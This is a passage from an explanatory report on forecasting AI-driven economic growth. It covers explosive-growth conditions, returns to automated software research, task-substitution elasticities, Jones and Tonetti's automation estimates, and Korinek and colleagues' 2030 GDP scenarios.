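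Today's economy produces roughly a third of the value of its capital each year, and at that rate the formula gives growth of only 3.3 percent. Growth depends on how quickly a machine pays for itself, so full automation of production doesn't necessarily make growth explosive immediately. But if A then improves by 2 percent a year, growth reaches nearly 12 percent after 35 years and keeps rising. Aghion, Jones and Jones call this a Type I explosion.

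Land and raw materials could prevent the growth rate from rising forever. Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources in income below 5 percent. If the other 95 percent went to machines, the baseline formula from the previous section, with TFP growth of 1 percent, would eventually give growth of 20 percent a year instead of 1.5 percent. They therefore consider it a robust result that automating production would greatly accelerate growth, while automating research alone may or may not do so.

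The two loops reinforce each other. If β is the difficulty of finding ideas, α the exponent on capital in production and ξ (xi) the exponent on capital in research, growth is hyperbolic when

ξ / (1 − α) > β

Trammell and Korinek take this condition from Aghion, Jones and Jones, who showed that growth can explode even while people still do part of the work in both production and research. If λ is 1, β is 3.1 and machines do all the research, the condition requires an α above 0.68, about twice its present value. With the same λ and β but an α of 0.95, machines would need to do only about 16 percent of the research.

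However, growth may not accelerate if faster progress makes research less profitable. Firms pay for research because a successful invention gives them a temporary lead over their competitors, and faster progress shortens that lead. Trammell and Korinek describe a model by Aghion, Jones and Jones in which innovation has two stages and AI speeds up only one of them. Inventors in the other stage lose their advantage sooner, so they invest less and growth falls. How much this effect matters depends on who pays for the research and why. A government or a company racing its rivals to build better AI may keep spending anyway.

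### A condition for several kinds of research

A single β for all research hides large differences between fields. According to Trammell and Korinek, semiconductor efficiency has grown about five times as fast as the workforce that improves it, so hardware has a d of about 0.2, far below the economy-wide 3.1. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model a network in which progress in one field speeds up research in others. They call growth explosive whenever its rate keeps rising, a weaker requirement than growth of 30 percent a year.

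The condition is easiest to follow if we divide research into software, hardware and everything else. "Effective computing power" means the number of chips, times the work each chip can do, times the efficiency of the software. Suppose effective computing power rises by 1 percent.

- If machines do a share f_S of software research, research effort there rises by f_S percent, and software eventually improves by f_S/d_S percent.
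- In the same way, hardware improves by f_H/d_H percent.
- General technology improves by f_A/d_A percent. This encourages investment, so output rises by that amount divided by 1−α, as in the baseline formula.
- If machines using this computing power do a share f_Y of the work in production, output rises by another f_Y percent.

Higher output pays for proportionally more chips, and the better software and hardware make each chip more useful. All four effects therefore come back as more effective computing power, and growth keeps accelerating if together they exceed the original 1 percent:

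f_S/d_S + f_H/d_H + f_A/((1−α) × d_A) + f_Y > 1

Similarly, an epidemic spreads when each case causes more than one new case. The formula assumes that the shares f act as fixed exponents and that the economy spends a constant share of output on chips. Davidson and colleagues call the first two terms the technological feedback loop and the last two the economic feedback loop, in which higher output finances more research.

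The estimates discussed below suggest a d of about 1 for software. The following sums for several cases use that value, the semiconductor figure of 0.2 for hardware, Bloom and colleagues' economy-wide figure of 3.1 for general research, and a capital share of one third.

| What machines do | Software | Hardware | General research | Production | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 percent of everything | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.97 |
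| 20 percent of hardware research | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| All software research | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| All general research | 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.48 |
| All software research, 5 percent of everything else | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1.32 |

The first three rows are all at the threshold or just below it. Automating 13 percent of the work everywhere would have about the same effect as automating all of software research and nothing else, because automating even a small share of hardware research contributes so much. Automating all of general research would get less than halfway to the threshold.

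Feedback can raise growth substantially even when the sum is below one. In the long run, it multiplies growth from outside the loop, such as population growth, by 1/(1 − sum). A sum of 0.5 doubles that growth, and a sum of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. Crossing the threshold therefore changes a forecast less abruptly than it might seem, at least if the forecast runs long enough for the slower multiplication to take effect.

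Davidson and colleagues simulated the case in the last row of the table, using a simple model calibrated to trends in AI progress. Complete automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere led to a singularity within six years. The six years start when that automation is reached, so a forecaster has to estimate that date separately. Davidson and colleagues add that hard-to-automate tasks don't prevent a singularity if automation advances fast enough.

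Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite two measures from Anthropic of how much of the work machines do now. AI wrote over 80 percent of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, but in August it completed only 26 percent of research and development work with no more than high-level human supervision. The second measure is closer to what f_S means. With a software share of 0.26 and nothing automated elsewhere, the sum is 0.26.

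### From software to GDP

Software can improve explosively without causing explosive economic growth. If machines did all the software research and nothing else, and d for software were somewhat below 1, software would improve explosively, but nobody would use it to make anything. Computing power affects output only through the last two terms of the condition.

With 5 percent automation in general research and production, those terms add up to 0.074. A thousandfold rise in effective computing power would then raise output by about 67 percent in the long run, and doubling output would take a rise of more than ten-thousandfold. A forecaster could therefore accept a rapid acceleration in AI and still project fairly modest growth in GDP. But the automated shares, f_A and f_Y, would presumably rise if AI improved a thousandfold. The forecast then depends on how fast they rise, which the simulation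 leaves out by holding both at 5 percent.

### How well anyone knows the returns to software research

Whether the condition holds depends most on the value of d for software. Researchers usually publish its inverse, r, the returns to research. An r of 1 means that doubling the total research ever done on software doubles software efficiency. If efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort.

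*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) calculates r for recent AI. Its main evidence on efficiency is the fall in the computing power a model needs to reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Combining this with three estimates from model training gives an efficiency improvement of about 2.5-fold a year, or 0.92 on a logarithmic scale. Research staff at the leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, or 0.86 on the same scale. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives an r of 1.07.

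This estimate of r is sensitive to how fast efficiency grew. It would be 0.8 if efficiency had doubled each year and 1.3 if it had tripled. Tadepalli also compares the result with earlier estimates for computer chess by Erdil and colleagues, for computer vision by Davidson and Houlden, and for vision and language models by Ho and Whitfill. The last column below applies the condition to each estimate, assuming full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere.

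| Field | Source | r | Range of r | Sum in the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.15 (0.85–1.44) |
| Recent AI models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 1.39 (0.77–2.84) |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 1.52 (0.72–3.92) |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 1.58 (1.05–2.41) |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 2.21 (1.39–3.53) |

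Every central estimate gives a sum above one, but three of the five ranges extend below it. The sum falls below one if r is less than about 0.68. If research staff has grown as fast as Tadepalli estimates, r would be that low only if software efficiency has been improving less than 1.8-fold a year.

The 0.68 threshold depends heavily on hardware research, which accounts for 0.25 of the 0.32 that 5 percent automation outside software contributes. If hardware research had the same diminishing returns as research in general, r would have to be above about 0.91, and the chess estimate would fall below that. With no automation outside software, r would have to exceed 1.

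The estimates of r could be too high or too low. Chan and colleagues point out that computing power grew rapidly during the period the data cover, so some of the gains attributed to better software may have come from larger computers. For example, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, gives much larger gains at high computing power than at low. Estimates that include such gains would be too high for a world in which software improves but the number of chips stays fixed. Estimates could be too low because most leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, and the possibility that a better researcher is worth more than any number of mediocre ones. The measures of research effort are also crude. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each field.

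Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random from ranges that span the published evidence. Software progress kept accelerating by itself, with fixed numbers of chips and human researchers, in 49 percent of the draws. This isn't a probability, as Tadepalli says, because somebody had to choose the ranges. What the exercise does show is where better data would help most. Among the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, none had an explosion, and among the fastest fifth, 85 percent did. (The model also requires AI to take over new research tasks fast enough, but this was less often the obstacle.)

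Software research uses labour and also computing power to run experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that whether progress explodes also depends on how easily one can replace the other, which r doesn't capture. If researchers can easily replace experiments with labour, an r above 1 is enough. If they can't, a fixed stock of chips limits progress however many AI researchers there are, and progress could explode only if β is negative. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed, because nobody knows whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

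### Limits on parallel research

All these calculations assume that adding researchers always speeds up progress, even if each doubling adds less than the one before. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) argues that this can't be right for very large numbers of researchers. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, and some of these steps have to wait for others.

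Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort people or machines can usefully apply at once. Better tools, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents, raise the ceiling. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as research effort, the usual condition for an explosion still holds. If it rises more slowly, the explosion may be slower, or may not happen if the ceiling rises slowly enough.

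Calculations by Chan and colleagues illustrate how much this matters. They average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and assume that AI has taken over all software research. Under these assumptions, software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. If the pattern continued, efficiency would reach infinity two months later.

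Now suppose that a fairly modest limit on parallel work applies from the beginning, so that doubling research effort raises usable effort by only 74 percent (equivalent to raising research effort to the power of 0.8). Each doubling then takes 93 percent as long as the one before, and the model reaches infinity in about five years instead of 19 months. If the limit were slightly tighter, with a power of 0.72 or less, growth would not accelerate at all.

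Forecasters can't locate this ceiling from historical estimates of r because, in Trammell's view, a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. He notes that AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share all their results. He still expects automated research to speed up innovation a great deal. He proposes measuring the ceiling by giving increasing numbers of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and seeing when the extra agents start to duplicate each other's work. Until someone does this on a large scale, a forecaster should run the model with several values for the ceiling rather than rely on r alone.

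### Delays between rounds of improvement

The equations so far also assume that each improvement immediately helps with the next. In practice, people or AI systems must first build and train a new model. The philosopher Toby Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. Ord (2026) proves in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that output or capability can reach infinity at a definite date only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period.

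If the first round takes two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, infinitely many rounds take four years in total. If the nth round instead takes 2/n years (2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on), the rounds still shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit and there is no singularity. There is also no singularity if every round takes at least some minimum time, such as a day, however large each improvement is. Even without a singularity, growth can be faster than any exponential.

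If the speed of progress changes only when a new model replaces the old one, it never becomes infinite, but a forecaster still has to account for rapid acceleration. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, speed changes continuously and becomes infinite after 17 months. With the same numbers but a new model every three months, progress after 18 months is ten times as fast as at the start, and after 21 months it is 65 times as fast. With a new model every year, it is nine times as fast after two years.

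Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more, although developers can also improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch. Hardware delays are longer because new chips require years of manufacturing and construction. This weakens the case for a singularity within six years, since hardware supplies most of the margin above the threshold in the last row of the first table. If better chips take several years to arrive, the r that software research needs in the meantime rises from 0.68 towards 1. Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 would then be barely high enough, and the chess estimate of 0.83 would be too low.

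## Adding bottlenecks: how scarce tasks slow the acceleration

The equations in the previous section give each kind of work a fixed exponent. A thousandfold rise in computing power therefore multiplies output by a fixed amount, no matter how scarce the other inputs are, and an infinite supply of one input makes output infinite. In real production, scarce inputs limit output. A restaurant with unlimited free software still needs cooks, a kitchen and food. Economists include this limit in a forecast by using a task model, in which output comes from many tasks, each done by people or machines.

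### The elasticity of substitution

Most task models combine the tasks with a constant elasticity of substitution. With Y for total output, Y₁, Y₂ and so on for the amount of each task, and a₁, a₂ and so on for their weights:

Y = (a₁ × Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + a₂ × Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity, σ (sigma), measures how easily one task can replace another. When a task's relative price falls by 1 percent, firms use σ percent more of it relative to the others.

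Suppose two tasks are equally important, and machines make the first 100 times as plentiful while the second stays the same. If σ is 2, output rises about 30-fold, because firms can largely do without the second task. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function used in the official projections, and output rises tenfold. If σ is 0.5, output almost doubles, and even an infinite amount of the first task would only double output. If σ is close to zero, output hardly rises at all.

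Below one, then, the scarce tasks limit the total, and the hard-to-automate ones among them are the weak links. A task that becomes plentiful also becomes so cheap that its share of income falls. In the example with σ at 0.5, the first task's share drops from 50 percent to 1 percent. Something similar has happened to computers. The share of US business income that goes to them rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and then fell to 3.0 percent, although chips have 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. (The data are from 2024, so they miss much of the recent spending on AI chips.)

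Economists usually assume that people and machines are perfect substitutes within a single task, so the cheaper one does the work. A machine can therefore replace people completely in one task while another task still limits economic growth.

### How much infinite software is worth

Suppose a group of tasks that earns a share s of national income becomes infinitely productive and nothing else changes. If σ is below one, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the group's term in the formula falls to zero. The sum in brackets shrinks to 1 − s of its old value, and output rises by the factor

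(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

At an elasticity of 0.5, the outer exponent is one, so output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s), where s is the group's share of income. Software is about 2 percent of US GDP, so infinitely good software would raise output by about 2 percent. Output would double if the group's share were half and rise tenfold if it were 90 percent.

| Share of income made infinitely productive | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
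|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50 percent | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90 percent | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99 percent | 3.2 | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

The elasticity hardly affects the top row but almost entirely determines the bottom row. Published estimates use different elasticities, sometimes even when they come from the same economist. In a talk in May 2026, Jones put the gain from infinite software at software's share of GDP, an approximation that holds at an elasticity of 0.5 as long as the share is small. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a summary of Jones's journal article by the journal's managing editor, puts the rise in GDP at 19 percent if AI replaces half of all inputs, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.2.

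The calculation leaves out what displaced workers could produce in other tasks. Suppose half of all workers do cognitive tasks and earn a third of GDP, the other half do other tasks and earn another third, and the rest goes to the owners of machines. If AI takes over the cognitive tasks with infinite productivity, the formula gives a gain of 19 percent at an elasticity of 0.3. If the displaced workers all moved to the other labour tasks and were as good at them as the people already there, output would rise by 48 percent. Few lawyers would be as good at electrical work as electricians are, so the true gain is probably between 19 and 48 percent.

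Jones points out that weak links also magnify damage, for example if AI helps somebody hack the financial system. By the same formula, losing 90 percent of the economy's software would cut output by 15 percent at an elasticity of 0.5 and by half at 0.3. A forecaster who uses a low elasticity to limit the upside should therefore allow for a larger downside.

### Why growth fades if the list of tasks is fixed

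Rapid progress on some tasks raises growth only for a while. Suppose machines do tasks that earn half of income and get better at 30 percent a year, while people do the rest and get better at 1 percent a year. With σ at 0.5, output at first grows by 15.5 percent a year. Growth falls to 2.5 percent after ten years and 1.1 percent after 20, because the machines' tasks become so cheap that their share of income shrinks, reaching 5 percent by year ten. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who noticed that slowly improving services such as live music take up a growing share of spending. Aghion and colleagues built it into the theory of AI and growth.

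Growth stays high only if machines keep taking over more tasks. The forecaster therefore has to estimate how fast they do so, as well as the elasticity.

### Measuring automation since 1950

*Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) is the main attempt to measure that speed. Its numbers have changed between drafts, and the latest draft is a working paper dated 23 November 2026. The results below are from the March 2026 version unless another date is given.

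Jones and Tonetti split TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × machines' lead

The baseline is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus improvements that have nothing to do with who does the work. The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve at their own tasks than people do at theirs. For US private business from 1950 to 2023, the March version puts the baseline at −0.1 percent a year, capital's share at 0.35 and the machines' lead at 3.6 points, which adds up to TFP growth of about 1.2 percent. People have hardly become better at given tasks, on this account, and nearly all the growth came from handing tasks to machines that kept improving. (The statistics already take out the effect of longer schooling.)

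Calculating the baseline requires knowing how fast automation proceeded. As machines take over tasks, the same workers concentrate on fewer of them, which raises measured labour productivity even if no one gets better at any task. Jones and Tonetti subtract this effect, which equals the automation rate divided by 1 − σ. If σ is 0.3 and machines take over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, subtracting the effect from measured growth of 2.3 percent gives 2.3 − 1.7/0.7, or about −0.1 percent a year. This step assumes that firms, at least on average, automate the tasks with high labour costs first.

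No statistical agency records which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. For each industry, the tool listed at least 100 essential tasks that existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do. It then estimated, decade by decade, how far machines had taken over each task. For private business as a whole, the estimated automated share rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023.

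They used these estimates to work out what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. At least 87 percent of TFP growth in private business would have disappeared. Machines would have become extremely good at the tasks they already did, and capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing.

This result depends on both doubtful inputs. At an elasticity of 0.1 the lost growth is 57 percent, and at 0.5 it is 134 percent, meaning that TFP would have fallen. The higher elasticity also implies a baseline of −0.9 percent a year, which would mean that people had been getting steadily worse at their work since 1950. So either the elasticity is below 0.5 or automation was slower than ChatGPT estimated. If automation was only half as fast as estimated, the machines' lead shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the argument loses most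 of its support. In the January 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti found that "essentially all" of the growth would disappear, and they called the use of ChatGPT the key weak link in the results.

Jones and Tonetti base their elasticity of substitution between tasks on studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour. They cite a review by Gechert and colleagues with a mean estimate of 0.3, and individual studies with values between 0.4 and 0.7. Firms can replace labour with capital partly by moving whole tasks to machines, so Jones and Tonetti regard these figures as upper bounds on the elasticity between tasks. Tadepalli notes that other models of AI and growth use 0.5 to 0.67, based on the same kind of evidence, which is too high if Jones and Tonetti are right. The difference matters because making half the economy infinitely productive raises output by 35 percent at an elasticity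 of 0.3 and fourfold at 0.67.

### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti then add feedback. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They run the model twice, once with machines improving as they have in private business and once with the whole economy behaving like the computer industry, where the machines' lead was 9.5 points a year.

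If historical trends continue, growth rises from 2 percent a year in 2020 to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent above the old trend. In the computer version, growth passes 6 percent in 2030 and approaches 10 percent in 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060.

Each simulation has three variants: machines eventually do every task, the human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, or 3 percent of tasks always need people. In the last variant, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5 percent a year. If historical trends continue, the three variants are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. A forecast to 2060 on that path therefore doesn't need to settle whether some tasks will always need people, but on the computer path the forecast depends heavily on the answer.

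A single number measures the strength of the feedback and does the same job as the sum in the previous section's explosion condition. It is 0.95 if history continues and 2.06 in the computer version. A rough formula that Jones and Tonetti give for it yields about 0.8 at an elasticity of 0.1 and 1.3 at 0.5, so whether history is already on course for an explosion depends on which plausible elasticity one picks. (Even at 0.5, a rough calculation puts the explosion more than a century away.)

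The first section's formula for the date of a singularity gives 1/(1.06 × 0.042), or about 23 years, for the computer version. The full model takes about 40 years because the weak links have to be eliminated first. It also starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, more than twice the actual trend. A forecaster should therefore decide when the economy might start to behave like the computer industry and count forward from then, rather than copy the date 2060.

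The projections differ noticeably between versions. On the slow path, income in 2060 was 19 percent above trend in the January draft, 13 percent in the March draft and 15 percent in Jones's slides from May. On the fast path, growth in 2040 rose from 9.6 percent in March to 13 percent in May, and income in 2050 rose from about 7 times the old trend to more than 23 times. These are normal revisions to a preliminary paper, and no events in the world justified them, so anyone who quotes a figure should give the version.

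### How fast machines would have to take over

The same accounting lets us compare these paths with others. If capital's share of income is stable and the baseline doesn't change, growth rises by 1/(1 − σ) percentage points for each percentage point increase in the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. That is 1.1 points if the elasticity σ is 0.1, 1.4 if it is 0.3, and 2 if it is 0.5. The table starts from 2 percent growth and the historical automation rate of 1.7 percent.

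| Growth in income per person | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1.7% of remaining tasks a year | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 5 percent | 4.4% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| 10 percent | 8.9% | 7.3% | 5.7% |
| 30 percent | 27% | 21% | 16% |

Growth of 5 percent requires automation at roughly twice the historical pace. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the computer and software industries have already automated that fast. Explosive growth at an elasticity of 0.3 would require the share of tasks done by machines to rise from 81 percent to about 98 percent in ten years. The rise from 33 to 81 percent took 73 years.

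### Objections to the slow path

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a post on an investor's blog, predicts such a jump. It forecasts general-purpose robots about as capable as a typical worker around the end of this decade, and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. It argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour.

In the model, if machines do every task, output is proportional to capital again and growth can explode at any elasticity of substitution between tasks, as Jones and Tonetti's own full-automation variant shows. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) shows that an economy whose machines learn from data becomes fully automated in the limit, even when tasks are hard to substitute for one another. But this result doesn't establish when full automation would happen, and the dispute is almost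 entirely about timing.

Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep doing for decades include looking after a confused patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten. Bayesian Investor replies that machines will do whichever of these tasks growth requires. Which tasks those are depends on what growth means. An economy can build more robots and power stations without automating kindergartens, so the feedback loop of machines making more machines might run anyway. But GDP includes kindergartens, so if parents keep paying for human teachers, this work will take a rising share of income and slow measured growth. A forecaster should therefore distinguish weak links that are needed to make machines from those that people only want to consume.

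Another complaint is that the simulations assume slow automation. In them, a single stock of ideas raises productivity in every task, and the order in which tasks are automated comes from a curve fitted to past data. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the rewards are greatest. He would also separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so that AI can improve itself, and add digital workers as an input that can multiply much faster than people. Bayesian Investor adds that the data end between 2017 and 2023, before recent AI could have had much effect on them.

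The end date is a real weakness. The point about incentives is less damaging, because firms have always had reason to automate their most expensive tasks, and Jones and Tonetti assume that they did. Seventy years of such efforts, including the use of computers and the internet, produced a fairly steady rate of about 2 percent a year, which slowed slightly after 2000. Jones also gives examples of slow automation. Self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the US defence research agency's 2005 race for them. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals in 2016 to stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists, and they are better paid, because reading scans is only part of their job.

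Still, this history includes no machine that can learn most tasks without being redesigned. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones and Tonetti's slow path with the earlier result of Davidson and colleagues that bottlenecks need not prevent a singularity. The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the automation rate. We can't tell from evidence before 2023 which assumption is right for the 2030s.

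Firms can also reorganise around a scarce task. When machines take over part of a job, the worker has more time for the rest. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) finds that labour income can rise as a result, because automation makes the remaining bottlenecks more valuable. It also shows that firms may have to automate several tasks at once or none, so adoption can come in jumps even when the technology improves smoothly. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI tends to carry out neighbouring steps in a chain, and does less of a job when the steps suited to it are scattered. A firm can therefore automate more without better AI by putting those steps next to each other.

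Reorganisation makes the effective elasticity higher over a decade than over a year. The estimates of substitution between capital and labour already include some reorganisation, which is another reason to treat them as upper bounds on the elasticity between tasks. But they can't include reorganisation that nobody has tried yet, such as designing a company around AI workers from the start. I would be wary of using a single value for both 2027 and 2060.

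### Energy, materials, building time and law

Even if machines do all the work, other constraints may remain. Conversable Economist lists land, natural resources, and slow organisational and political change. Bayesian Investor expects energy to be a tighter limit than labour after 2030.

Natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income. With fixed exponents, which the previous section used to estimate 20 percent growth with automated production, a share that small means scarce resources slow growth only a little. Under the weak-link formula, however, if an input with a 5 percent share can't grow at all while everything else becomes infinite, output stops at 20 times today's level when the elasticity is 0.5 and at 3.6 times when it is 0.3. A small share today is therefore a poor guide to how tight a limit will become. Land is nearly fixed, but machines can mine more ore and build more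 solar panels, so the limit from energy and materials depends mostly on how fast their supply can expand.

Building time matters most when growth is fast. An economy growing at 30 percent a year is 3.7 times as large after five years, so a power line that takes five years to build has to be planned for an economy of that size. The capital stock has to keep up too. Jones and Tonetti start with capital worth 2.5 years of output and investment of 20 percent of output. At that ratio, and if capital lasted as long as it does now, growing it at 30 percent a year would take 87.5 percent of output. To do it with a quarter of output, the economy would have to run on capital worth less than nine months of output. A forecaster who projects explosive growth has to explain what kind of machines and buildings could be that productive, and how quickly they could replace the present stock.

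Governments can create a weak link through regulation. If the law reserves tasks worth 5 percent of income for people, it imposes the same cap as a fixed natural resource with that share, however capable the machines are. But governments can lift this cap, and the pressure to do so grows with the income forgone. Countries can also set different rules, so a restriction in one may move growth elsewhere instead of preventing it.

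Erdil and Besiroglu considered these limits in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), which reviews nine arguments against explosive growth. They judged most of the nine unlikely to be decisive, but left the severity of regulation and physical bottlenecks in production among the main open questions. They concluded that explosive growth is plausible once AI can broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. That is a reason to give each limit its own scenario in a forecast, because simply lowering the growth rate to allow for both would hide which one accounts for the slower growth.

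### What to report

A forecast that uses a task model should state the elasticity, its source, and the results at two other values. A forecaster could write, "Machines take over 7.3 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. With an elasticity of 0.3, a value taken from studies of capital and labour, income per person grows by 10 percent a year. With 0.1 it grows by 8.2 percent, and with 0.5 by 13.2 percent."

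The range is narrower than one might expect from the arguments about elasticities. At an elasticity of 0.3, cutting the automation rate to its historical 1.7 percent would lower growth from 10 percent to 2 percent, a much larger change than any in the example. The elasticity matters far more for a level forecast, such as output after machines have taken over 90 percent of the economy, where the three results may differ by a factor of eight. The forecaster should also state which tasks, if any, humans will always do, because on a fast path that assumption determines whether growth explodes or dies away.

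## Turning AI progress into dated growth scenarios

A task model turns an automation rate into a growth rate, but a forecaster also has to say when the automation happens. Past data can't supply the dates, because machines that can learn most kinds of office work are only a few years old. Some modellers measure what AI does today and assume values for a later year. Others start from computing power and work out when there will be enough for machines to do each task.

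### From capability to output

Korinek and colleagues start from today's use of AI and simulate the US economy month by month to the beginning of 2030. In their middle scenario, which they call substantial, AI can by then help with or take over 30 percent of the work people are paid for. People actually use it for 40 percent of that work, so AI is involved in 12 percent of the total. Each of those tasks becomes about 36 percent cheaper, a fall of 0.45 on a logarithmic scale. Since labour makes up 60 percent of costs,

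rise in TFP ≈ 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

or about 3 percent. GDP rises by 8.3 percent, well over twice as much, and nearly all the difference comes from capital. When software takes over a task, the economy needs more data centres for it, and the people who used to do it can work elsewhere. By 2030 the capital stock is 14 percent larger than it would have been without AI, which adds about 5 points to GDP. Higher unemployment takes a little away.

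Two further inputs determine how much capital the economy needs: the share of AI's work that it does alone instead of alongside a worker, and the number of new tasks for people that appear for each task automated. Neither has much effect on TFP, because a saving raises TFP equally whether people or machines make it, but both affect how much income and work move from people to machines.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
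|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on work done with AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work that it does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
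| Capital stock, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

All three scenarios start in mid-2026, with AI able to affect 14 percent of work and people using it for a tenth of that work. Both shares then follow S-shaped curves, and almost all of the divergence between scenarios comes after 2027. Until then, data on the inputs may be a better guide than GDP to which scenario is closest.

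The publisher, the Anthropic Institute, belongs to Anthropic, which sells the AI model Claude and benefits if people expect a lot from AI. The starting value of 14 percent also comes from records of how people use Claude at work, which are only a proxy for general AI use. But the assumed gains per task are fairly cautious. An estimate based on conversations with Claude put the gain at 1.6 on the logarithmic scale (roughly a fivefold rise in productivity), and the scenarios start at about a quarter of that. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, and a sceptical reader can change the inputs and rerun the model.

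### Where would the capital come from?

I think the assumption about capital growth is the weakest part of the extreme scenario. In the model, the capital stock rises by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in what capital earns. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that five years of saving at historical rates would supply less capital than this. They chose a high ratio because much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which investors around the world can finance and companies can build in a year or two.

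The capital stock is worth about three and a half years of GDP, so raising it by 56 percent takes about two years' worth of GDP on top of ordinary investment. Spread over the three and a half years from mid-2026, that is more than half of no-AI GDP each year, and even the substantial scenario needs about 14 percent. Foreign investors could provide some of this for the United States, but the world as a whole has no outside lenders.

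Output depends heavily on how strongly capital responds to its return. If capital responds only one for one, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21 percent higher in 2030 instead of 32 percent. If investors supply any amount at an unchanged return, GDP is 43 percent higher. Forecasters should divide the extra capital by the number of years available and check whether the economy could plausibly invest that much each year.

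### What the public's expectations imply

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults about the model's inputs, through the polling firm Morning Consult in August 2026. Respondents predicted when AI would match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing routine business emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. They also predicted how widely people would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would need to find a job in a new occupation.

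The median respondent expects AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030, people to use it for 40 percent of what it can do, and suitable tasks to take a third less time with AI. Opinions vary widely. Thirty-nine percent expect AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by the end of 2030, while 40 percent say it never will. About 30 percent expect AI to save no time, even on tasks that suit it.

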